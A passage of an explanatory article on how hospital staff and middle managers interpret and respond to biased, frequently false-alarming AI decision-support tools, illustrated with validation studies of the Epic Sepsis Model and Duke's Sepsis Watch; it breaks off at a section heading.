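# How clinicians and middle managers make sense of biased, over-alerting AI decision-support tools in hospitals

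## What the tools do, how they go wrong, and what sensemaking means

Hospitals run artificial intelligence (AI) on patients' records and scans to catch illness that busy staff might miss. Most of these systems are statistical models that developers fit to data from past patients and hospitals apply to new ones. They are usually called decision-support tools, because they give clinicians a score, alert, mark or recommendation about a patient but leave the decision to them.

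Many of these tools are often wrong. They raise alarms for patients who turn out to be fine, and some are less accurate for women or for Black patients than for others. Clinicians still have to work with them. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, observed that healthcare professionals lack guidelines on what part AI should play in their decisions. So clinicians on the ward and in the X-ray reading room work this out for themselves, together with middle managers.

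### What the tools produce and who sees it

Some tools use the vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and drugs in a patient's electronic record to calculate the risk that the patient has or will soon develop some condition. They update this risk score as new values arrive and send an alert when it passes a set value, called the alert threshold. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

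Who receives the alert depends on how the hospital sets up the tool. It may appear when a doctor or nurse opens the patient's chart, reach the bedside nurse by phone, or go to a nurse elsewhere who watches a list of scores and calls the ward. Other risk scores are used only away from the bedside. For example, an office might use one to choose which patients to offer extra help, and the treating doctor may not know the score exists.

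Image tools mark suspicious spots on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), grade the damage on a brain scan, or move an urgent scan up the queue. The radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans, normally sees this output, either before or after forming her own view. An emergency doctor who orders a scan usually gets only the radiologist's report.

A radiologist can immediately check a tool's mark against the image in front of her, but a nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to look for evidence. Some of that evidence, such as blood culture results, takes a day or more to come back.

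### Good on paper, mostly wrong on the ward

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the tool raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it raises none. Developers like to report these two, but neither answers the question a nurse has when her phone buzzes, which is how likely this alert is to be right. That figure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that turn out to be right. It depends on sensitivity, on specificity and on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition in the first place:

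PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The top line counts the correct alerts. The bottom line adds the false positives, which are alerts or marks for a condition the patient does not have. As an example, an invented tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 patients in two different places.

| | Condition in 2% of patients | Condition in 20% of patients |
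|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 20 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 18 | 180 |
| Patients without the condition | 980 | 800 |
| False positives | 98 | 80 |
| All alerts | 116 | 260 |
| PPV | about 16% | about 69% |

Both columns describe the same tool. About two in three alerts are right on an intensive care unit, where the condition is common, but only one in six is right on a general ward, where the condition is rare and many more healthy patients can trigger false alerts. A developer who tested the tool on very sick patients could publish accurate figures that would badly mislead staff on a general ward.

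Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but makes the tool miss more sick patients. Suppose a higher threshold raises specificity to 98% and lowers sensitivity to 60%. At 2% prevalence, the ward now gets about 32 alerts instead of 116, and 12 of them are correct, for a PPV of about 38%. But the tool now misses eight of the twenty sick patients, up from two. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how bad a missed case is and how much time a false alarm takes up, and the formula doesn't account for either.

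Published studies often also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Because the AUC averages over every possible threshold and ignores prevalence, it is useful for comparing two models, but a manager cannot tell from it how many false alarms her ward will get.

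### Where bias comes from

The errors described so far fall on patients at random. A tool is biased if its errors fall systematically more on some groups of patients than on others, or if it is systematically wrong in one kind of case. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues, 2023) lists many ways this happens, and three of them matter most for hospital tools.

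The data used to train a tool may not represent the patients it is used on. Ueda and colleagues note that developers trained many heart disease risk scores mainly on data from men, and that these scores misjudge the risk for women, whose symptoms and risk factors differ.

A tool can also go wrong when its label, the outcome it is trained to predict, is a poor proxy for what its developers care about, which is often not in the records. Developers of commercial software that predicted patients' need for care used the cost of care as the label, and the software underestimated the needs of Black patients compared with White patients in a similar condition. More data would not have fixed this, because the model would still have been predicting cost.

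A tool can also do worse for some patients because of the measurements that go into it, even if the model is sound and the label correct. Staff may take fewer vital signs from patients in contact isolation (kept apart to stop an infection spreading), so a model has less data when one of them gets worse. Photographs show a melanoma less clearly on dark skin than on light skin.

A tool can also become less accurate after it is built because of dataset shift, a change in patients or practice. The hospital may treat a different population, its laboratory may change equipment, or its doctors may start ordering a test earlier. Ueda and colleagues describe a model for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays that did markedly better on new images from the institution that had supplied its training data than on images from other hospitals. This is the argument for local validation, in which a hospital tests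 a tool on its own patients.

### What one clinician can notice

A clinician can recognise a false alarm by examining the patient and finding nothing wrong, and after a few weeks she has a fair idea of how often this happens. A difference in error rates between groups of patients is harder to recognise.

If a ward treats 1,000 patients a year, 200 of them from a minority group, and 2% of patients have the condition, about four patients in that group have it each year. A tool with 75% sensitivity for the group and 90% for everyone else would miss an average of one of those four. With 90% sensitivity for everyone, it would miss 0.4. The difference is less than one patient a year across all the nurses and doctors on every shift. A missed case also produces no alert, so nothing prompts staff to think about the tool.

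False alarms are easier to count, but the counts can mislead. PPV depends on prevalence, so if a condition is rarer in young patients than in old ones, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity for both groups will produce a larger share of false alerts for the young. A nurse who noticed this difference would be right, but it would not show that the tool is less accurate for the young. The difference may still do harm. Ueda and colleagues warn that where PPV is disproportionately low for a disadvantaged group, its members may lose out on clinical attention or social services.

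To tell these things apart, someone needs a list of all patients over many months, including those without an alert, that records each patient's group and eventual diagnosis. Ueda and colleagues cite a proposal that hospitals create a department for this kind of checking.

### Too little trust and too much

Alert fatigue is the decline in staff's attention to alerts after many that needed no action. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) trace it to frequent alerts of low specificity. They also report that clinicians override many drug safety warnings, meaning they decide to dismiss the tool's output or act against it. Even the invented tool above, with a specificity of 90%, would cause alert fatigue on a general ward, so low specificity is not the only cause.

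Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow a machine's output even when one's own evidence points elsewhere. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke cite several studies in which physicians at all levels of expertise failed to dismiss bad advice from a computer, though less expert physicians were more prone to this. They also note that people follow bad advice from other people, so the tendency may not be specific to machines, and that some experiments instead find an aversion to advice from algorithms. It would therefore be rash to assume that clinicians in general lean towards either following or rejecting such advice.

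Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the standard account of how much trust is appropriate, predates these tools. It reviews research on pilots, ships' crews and industrial plant operators. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, by contrast, is a behavior, and it does not always match trust. A doctor may trust a tool but never open it because she has no time, while another may distrust it but follow its advice because her department audits overrides.

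Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. People who trust automation too much misuse it, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did when they let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. People also reject useful automation when they trust it too little, as some paper-mill workers did with automatic controllers.

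Besides being at the right overall level, trust should vary with the function the automation is performing and with the circumstances of the moment. Lee and See call this the specificity of trust, which is unrelated to the specificity of a test. On the general ward in the example, a nurse would do well to treat an alert only as a reason to look in on the patient. The absence of an alert is right 99.8% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because 98% of the patients didn't have the condition anyway. In a hospital, then, trust calibration means matching reliance on a tool to how reliable it is for the case at hand, which takes more than a single good or bad opinion of the tool.

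Lee and See name three grounds for trusting automation: its performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. Clinicians often know little about the process, because many image tools rely on neural networks whose workings nobody can readily inspect. They have seen a tool's performance only on their own patients, whose outcomes they may not learn, so they have limited evidence of how reliable it is. Wong and colleagues found in 2025 that research on calibration in healthcare still tended to look at one factor at a time, such as the system's performance, and seldom at how the user, the risk and the setting act together.

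### Sensemaking

Nobody on the ward knows the tool's true reliability, which research on trust treats as a quantity that users estimate well or badly. A nurse might have an alert, a patient who looks well, a colleague who calls the tool useless and another who says it once caught a case she had missed. Organisation scholars call the work of putting these together sensemaking, which means forming an account of a puzzling situation that is good enough to act on.

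The idea of sensemaking comes chiefly from the American organisational psychologist Karl Weick, whose book *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995) influenced several leading thinkers on patient safety. In *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (2005), Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld describe how people put their circumstances into words to reach an understanding they can act on. Weick's *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (2020) presents this process as a loop in which people form hunches from a confused flow of events, put the hunches into words, and act on those words, which changes the events they then have to understand.

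The last step causes particular trouble with predictions. Weick discusses very premature infants whom doctors expect to die. If the doctors withdraw life support because of the prediction, they make it come true. A sepsis alert can instead prompt treatment that stops its prediction from coming true. If the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, nobody can say for certain whether the tool raised a false alarm or helped to prevent a disaster.

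Maitlis and Christianson (2014), in a review that shares the title of Weick's book *Sensemaking in Organizations*, write that sensemaking begins with events that are novel, ambiguous or confusing, or that otherwise violate expectations. Weick stresses interruption, because people who are absorbed in their work cope without much reflection until something stops them and makes them think about what they are doing. With a decision-support tool, the interruption is often a disagreement, such as when the tool marks a scan that the radiologist had read as normal. For a manager, it may be many complaints about a tool that the vendor had described as highly accurate.

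Not every anomaly interrupts people, however. People prefer continuity, and Weick cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's finding that, before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the people running the programme had come to treat recurring anomalies as routine. Over-alerting may work in the same way. Clinicians may puzzle over the first false alarm but ignore the two-hundredth, so a tool that is wrong very often could prompt less thought about its faults than one that is wrong occasionally.

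Sensemaking aims for a plausible account, which may not be a true one. Schildt, Mantere and Cornelissen (2020), in *Power in Sensemaking Processes*, argue that people look for coherence among what they observe, believe and do, and stop when the result is plausible enough. They can nearly always explain away a contradiction by attending to some facts and ignoring others. "It goes off for everyone after surgery" is a good working account of a tool, but it may be quite wrong. Weick's remedy is to believe an account and doubt it at the same time. Wildland firefighters, for example, post lookouts based on what they think the fire will do, but keep two escape routes open in case they are wrong.

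Sensemaking also happens between people, and researchers have named three of the processes involved. Sensedemanding is seeking information to reduce one's uncertainty, as when a nurse asks the informatics team why a patient's score jumped overnight. Sensegiving is trying to shape how others understand a situation, as when a department head presents a new tool as a second pair of eyes rather than a check on anyone's competence. Sensebreaking is trying to destroy an understanding that others hold, for instance by showing a confident team the cases it missed.

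Schildt and colleagues treat sensegiving and sensebreaking as uses of power, typically by managers over subordinates. They also argue that this power is seldom complete, because subordinates can use their expertise to get around it, and physicians have more expertise than most.

### The managers in between

Middle managers are well placed for all three moves. *Uncovering middle managers' role in healthcare innovation implementation* (Birken, Lee and Weiner, 2012) defines them as employees who report to top managers and supervise frontline staff. In a hospital, they run a ward, a department, a quality team or an informatics team. Many are nurses or other clinicians who were promoted for their clinical skill and often keep clinical duties, whereas chief executives are often not clinicians.

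Birken and colleagues propose that middle managers do four things when a hospital introduces something new. They pass on information about it, and they adapt that information so that general instructions make sense on their own unit. They mediate between strategy and daily work by turning executives' aims into tasks and tools. They also give staff reasons to think the effort is worthwhile. Managers pass information up as well as down. In a chronic disease programme at US community health centres, managers explained to clinicians that they would need a patient registry, and told senior leaders when the clinicians resisted the extra forms.

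Middle managers can also obstruct innovations. Birken and colleagues cite studies from other industries in which managers withheld information, stalled or criticized the innovation in front of staff. Their own account is a theory, illustrated with examples from health centres, not hospitals. They proposed it because earlier research had looked mostly at physicians and top managers. A later study, *Elaborating on theory with middle managers' experience implementing healthcare innovations in practice*, compared the four roles with examples from managers' own experience.

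Executives who start a change do not control its outcome. Julia Balogun and Gerry Johnson showed this in a 2004 study, which Johnson, Langley and colleagues (2007) reprinted as *Organizational restructuring and middle manager sensemaking*. Senior managers imposed a new decentralised structure on a company and then stayed largely out of the way. Middle managers worked out what it meant by talking to one another, and those conversations shaped the change. Rouleau and Balogun (2011), in *Middle Managers, Strategic Sensemaking and Discursive Competence*, likewise treat skill with language as central to how middle managers carry out a strategy. Neither work is about hospital AI. Few studies observe middle managers dealing with these tools, so applying the general theory here is partly guesswork.

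Birken and colleagues' account needs one correction here, because it assumes that an innovation has good evidence behind it and defines success as consistent, high-quality use. If a tool is wrong five times in six, or wrong more often for one group of patients, consistent use may be the wrong goal. The manager has to decide how strongly to promote the tool and which complaints are evidence of a fault rather than grumbling. She may also be the only person near the ward who can ask for the full list of patients, alerts and diagnoses, which is needed to detect a difference between groups.

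## Too many sepsis alerts: the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals switched it on. Researchers have since tested it at several of these hospitals, so we can compare staff complaints with how the model was performing.

### From score to alert

The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each item of data about the patient (x) by a fixed weight (b), adds the results together and converts the sum into a risk between 0 and 1:

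risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Its inputs include antibiotics, which later proved to be a problem. The software calculates a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes throughout the patient's stay.

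Each hospital sets its own alert threshold. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8, and that the operations committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. A single score of 6 is then enough to trigger an alert. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, so someone who stays for a week has hundreds of chances to trigger a false alert.

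Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Several things probably made this easy with Epic's model. More than half of US hospitals and health systems already ran Epic's record software, so they had no new vendor to assess. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, and a federal quality measure encourages early treatment, so not using a tool also carried a risk. Epic had accuracy figures, but the Michigan researchers complained in HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) that such figures were in confidential documents and had not been peer reviewed. A hospital that wanted its own figures had to agree on a definition of sepsis, apply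 it to thousands of records and find analysts to do the work.

### Eight alerts for every case

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of them. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

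The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, so it caught 843 among the 6,971 patients it flagged, for a PPV of 12%. Staff therefore got alerts for about eight patients for each one who had sepsis. The alerts carried some information, but not much. A patient's chance of having sepsis was 6.6% overall, 12% with an alert and 5.4% without one.

Healthcare Innovation reports the researchers' estimate that clinicians who responded to every alert would have to assess 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, compared with 15 if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. The estimate of 15 is nearly twice the eight calculated from the totals, presumably because the researchers used a stricter rule for which alerts counted as correct.

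The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. Epic had relied on billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic replied, in a statement carried by TechTarget, that the researchers had chosen a threshold that flags many patients and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The complaint about the threshold is weak, because a threshold of six is within the range Epic suggested and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

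Epic argued more convincingly in the same statement that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had sepsis and an alert but did not get antibiotics in time. Identifying them matters because early treatment of sepsis saves lives. But they made up one in every 38 patients with an alert, and the nurses who received the alerts had no way to tell which patients they were.

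### Alerts about patients already in treatment

Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already begun treatment. To test for this, Kamran and colleagues measured the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
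| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before any order for fluids, antibiotics, a lactate test or blood cultures | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so alerts that came before clinicians had ordered anything, with a PPV of 5%, were no better than picking patients at random. The model seems to have drawn much of its accuracy from the doctors' actions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) calls this possible "cribbing". If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order enters the record, the score goes up and the nurse gets an alert about something the doctor already knows.

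The bottom row may slightly understate the model's performance. Doctors also order fluids and lactate tests for other reasons, so an order does not always mean that someone suspected sepsis. Any model also has less data early in a stay. But the problem also appeared outside Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

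### The spring of 2020

Michigan's nurses did not have these figures when they complained of too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts because of their complaints in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' complaint by counting alerts at Michigan and in three other health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day.

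Across 24 hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose from 953 three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 1,363 three weeks after it, even though the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Larger hospitals generally saw an increase, while smaller ones varied more.

It is less clear what the increase meant. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to dataset shift. According to the letter, COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which led the hospital's clinical AI committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, to stop using the model. The 24-hospital study is more cautious, though it shares an author with the letter. It did not measure accuracy,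 and it attributes the higher share of alerts to cancelled elective surgery, which left the hospitals with sicker patients.

Cancelled surgery cannot fully explain the increase. If the hospitals had merely sent home 3,525 patients who never set off alerts, the same 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been a rate of 14%, and the total would not have risen. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or who had COVID-19. Many of them were in danger, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Some alerts may therefore have correctly identified very ill patients but still have been useless to a nurse whose instructions for responding were written for bacterial infections.

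The committee did not need to settle this before acting. It had a plausible explanation and many complaints from overworked staff, and a pause is easy to reverse. Michigan later turned the first version's alerts back on, and they continued until the second version replaced it in November 2024, more than three years after the hospital's own researchers had published the first version's PPV of 12%.

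About seven in eight alerts were wrong in 2018 and 2019, but the hospital paused the alerts only when their number jumped. This fits the idea that people get used to a constant nuisance and react to a change, though one hospital during a pandemic is weak evidence for it. Neither paper describes who took the complaints from the wards to the committee, but it was probably ward managers and senior nurses.

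### Signs of dataset shift that clinicians can see

Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to watch for disagreement between a model's predictions and their own judgement. A single disagreement means little. Patterns are more informative, such as the model starting to overestimate risk for one kind of patient or in one season, or behaving differently after an update to the record software. Clinicians are also likely to know before analysts do that their ward has started taking patients from a newly acquired hospital or that the laboratory has a new test.

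Changes in staff habits are harder to spot. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites research in which the timing of a laboratory test order often predicted a patient's outcome better than the result did. Doctors tend to order certain tests when they are worried, and a model can learn that pattern. Suppose a department adds one of these tests to the standard set for every new admission. The orders no longer reflect worry, but the model still treats them as a warning, so healthy patients' scores go up. A nurse would notice more alerts, but only someone who knew about the new order set could explain them.

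Finlayson and colleagues therefore divide the work between clinicians, who report what looks odd, and a committee, which monitors accuracy and tells clinicians what it did about their reports. Clinicians who never hear back have little reason to report the next problem.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that combines many small decision trees instead of adding up fixed weights. Hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists its inputs, which include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory values and nurses' assessments.

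Wong and colleagues' 2026 study is the largest independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model so far. It covered 227,091 hospital encounters between 2023 and 2025 in four US health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. To compare the four systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
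|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The second version did better than the first at every site. At the same sensitivity, the first version's PPV was 7% to 14%. The second version also depends less on what doctors have already done. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. The model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians, depending on the site.

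Most alerts were still wrong everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 validation, reported a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. The second version's AUC is also generally lower than those published for Duke's Sepsis Watch and Johns Hopkins's TREWS.

MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, which on its own would lower PPV, but its PPV was higher than Michigan's because the model's specificity was higher there. Michigan's hospital takes complicated cases from a wide area, and very sick patients can look septic when they are not. A nine-hospital study of the first version, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, had already found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. A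 manager therefore cannot take the PPV or the threshold from another hospital, even for the same software. For example, Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many of the cases that Michigan catches at 14.

The 2026 study also checked for bias by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that tracked how common sepsis was in each group. But this check could miss bias because the researchers counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the missed patients are recorded as not having sepsis, and the model is scored as correct when it misses them too.

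By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### How fatigue feels

For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. The doctors' alerts came from simple rules about drugs and routine care, and as far as the researchers knew, none came from AI. The interviews are still useful here because they describe what happens just before someone dismisses an alert.

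Some doctors no longer noticed certain alerts. One called them "part of the furniture". More often, doctors recognised an alert from its title or colour and closed it without reading the rest. Many considered this efficient and did not experience it as fatigue. They found alerts tiring when they had to stop and puzzle over them, and some eventually began to dismiss those quickly too, to save effort.

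Doctors objected mainly to alerts that were irrelevant, repetitive or badly timed, or that arrived several at once on top of pagers, phone calls and messages. The number of alerts was seldom their main complaint. These problems were worse on night shifts. An alert sent to a whole team got less attention, because each member could leave it to the others. Junior doctors also learned from watching colleagues click through alerts and complain about them, so new doctors can pick up a ward's opinion of a tool before using it. Some doctors became more careful after a mistake, but they tended to return to their old habits.

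The closest evidence on nurses and AI alerts is *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. The nurses read eight scenarios and rated how likely they would be to dismiss or change the tool's recommendation. Their intention to override, scored from 8 to 40, averaged 9.4 in the third of nurses with the least alert fatigue and 18.9 in the third with the most. Nurses with more moral distress, the feeling of being pressed to act against their professional judgement, also intended to override more. Moral distress accounted for about a third of the link between alert fatigue and override intention, and for less of it in teams where nurses felt safe to speak up.

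Clej and colleagues conclude that nurses' responses depend less on the technology than on workload, ethical strain and team climate. Their data cannot support this comparison, because they did not measure how accurate the alerts were. Their fatigue questionnaire also asks whether nurses dismiss alerts without fully reading them, so it partly measures the responses that fatigue is meant to explain. Only 47 of the nurses had any formal training on the tools, and the researchers had no records of what anyone did with a real alert. The survey is better evidence that fatigue, distress and reluctance to follow AI are correlated than that one causes another.

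### Two readings of a high override rate

In one of the survey's scenarios, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse says how likely she is to dismiss the alert. Dismissing it could be a sign of lost vigilance, but it is also usually the right decision when the PPV is 12%.

Suppose a ward gets 100 alerts, 12 of them correct, and staff override 88. The override rate is 88% whether they checked every patient and dismissed only the false alerts, or clicked at random and dismissed the alerts for about ten or eleven of the 12 patients with sepsis. An executive who tells the ward manager to lower that rate could be punishing staff who judged every alert correctly.

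To tell the two readings apart, the hospital needs to know for each alert whether the patient had sepsis, whether she was already being treated, and whether anyone checked her or her chart before dismissing it. Vigilant staff will override false alerts far more often than true ones. If staff have stopped paying attention, the two override rates will be close, and probably closer still on busy shifts. Newton and colleagues recommend also asking clinicians, because a quick dismissal can come from either skill or exhaustion. The diagnoses should come from reviewers who read the charts without knowing about the alert. Otherwise, if everyone ignores a patient's alert, staff may never take a culture, and her missed sepsis will be counted as a false alarm.

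The four health systems in the 2026 study replaced the first version of the model with the second and left the rest of the alert process as it was, so the PPV rose while little else changed. This offers another test of why staff overrode alerts. Overrides should have fallen over the following months if staff had been responding sensibly to a poor tool, but not if they had stopped looking at the alerts. The study did not report overrides, but the hospitals' records may well contain them.

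Present evidence better supports the view that ignoring alerts was a sensible response to the first version, at least for patients whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis, because an alert about them added nothing to what staff knew. This view is less convincing for the second version, since a 20% chance of a life-threatening illness is a good reason to check on a patient, though not to start treatment. Staff who learned to ignore the old alerts may also ignore better ones out of habit.

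### Fewer alerts, and whether patients benefit

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold, which gives fewer alerts but more missed cases. A suppression rule instead limits repeat alerts. In 2026, Wong and colleagues simulated one that silenced further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts at all four sites, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate. It can also delay a needed warning, since a patient who gets much worse in the third hour will not set off a new alert until the eight hours are over.

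How staff use alerts can matter more than how many they get. With the second version of the model, staff had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who would develop it at some point in the stay. The model is therefore better suited to listing patients for the team to discuss at its next meeting than to calling a nurse away from another patient.

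A hospital can also call a rapid response team automatically when a patient's score is high, so that a tired nurse no longer has to decide whether to call. False alarms then take up the team's time instead of the nurse's. Hospitals already use a proprietary score, the Deterioration Index, to predict which patients will get worse, but *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* raises the same concern as with the sepsis model, that few outsiders had tested it.

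A tool with many false alarms may still save lives. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments had introduced a sepsis alert. This is the best argument for tolerating false alarms, but the result covers many different systems, so it is weak evidence about Epic's.

The results of such studies also depend on how they make the comparison. If a hospital compares deaths before and after it switches an alert on, it credits the alert with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as staff training, a new treatment protocol or a milder flu season. What gets recorded as sepsis can also change. Finlayson and colleagues report that after the US government introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis nearly tripled and the reported death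 rate fell, even though billing codes don't treat patients. An alert that leads doctors to diagnose milder cases could likewise lower the death rate among diagnosed patients without preventing any deaths. A more reliable study would switch the alert on in different wards at randomly chosen times and count deaths among all patients, whatever their diagnosis.

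## Nurses and doctors around a sepsis alert: Duke and Johns Hopkins

At Michigan, the Epic model flagged about eight patients for each one who had sepsis, and nurses had to deal with the alerts in the middle of their other work. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had a nurse elsewhere in the building review the flagged patients and phone the doctor. A Johns Hopkins team sent its alerts straight to the clinicians treating the patient, but held each alert until there was something the clinicians could check. Researchers interviewed staff about the Duke and Johns Hopkins tools between October 2018 and April 2019, when both were new.

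### Why Duke put a nurse in between

Duke's previous automatic warning, a pop-up in the patient record, fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, according to *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020). Staff cancelled 86% of the notifications, and patients did no better. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied Duke's next attempt before its launch, gives a lower figure in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), saying that nurses dismissed 63% of the alerts. She found that clinicians often raised worries about alert fatigue with the new tool too.

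The clinicians behind the new tool, Sepsis Watch, thought that sepsis treatment at Duke failed mostly because of poor follow-up and less often because of late detection. SEP-1, the federal quality measure for sepsis, requires dozens of steps in the six hours after detection, and a pop-up alert doesn't catch a forgotten blood test. A nurse could screen the alerts, phone the doctor and then check that the team finished the treatment.

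The designers chose rapid response nurses, whose main job was already to monitor patients and give wards extra help when needed. The emergency department's attending physicians (the senior doctors in charge of its patients) had no time to watch another app (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*).

### From red card to phone call

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) built Sepsis Watch, which went live on 5 November 2018, according to DIHI's account, *Sepsis Watch™*. Every hour, a neural network scores each adult in the emergency department on their risk of meeting the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. A tablet app shows each patient as a card coloured yellow, orange or red for low, medium or high risk, or black if the patient already meets the definition.

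A score above 60% turns the card red. At that threshold the PPV was 20%, so about four in five red cards were false positives. A score of 60% therefore did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, though the colours at least keep nurses from reading the score as a probability.

The nurse could not diagnose or treat patients herself and was told to phone the attending physician about every red or black card. If the doctor thought the patient did not need treatment for sepsis, the nurse moved the card to a list of screened patients. If the doctor agreed with the alert, she moved it to a treatment list and made sure the tests and antibiotics followed.

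Formally, then, she filtered out nothing, because every false positive still reached a doctor, but it came as a call from a colleague. Sandhu and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven attending physicians between January and April 2019. The physicians said that they tended to ignore pop-ups but that a call got their attention at once. This helps when the alert is right, but it also means that false alerts distract doctors.

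In practice the nurses often filtered alerts by waiting for more results, because they were uncomfortable judging a patient on very little information. The delay could matter a great deal, since sepsis at Duke began on average two hours after admission. After the interviews, the project team changed the rule so that nurses no longer had to call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This removed redundant calls, but nurses still had to call about false positives that nobody had yet considered.

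### Calling the attending

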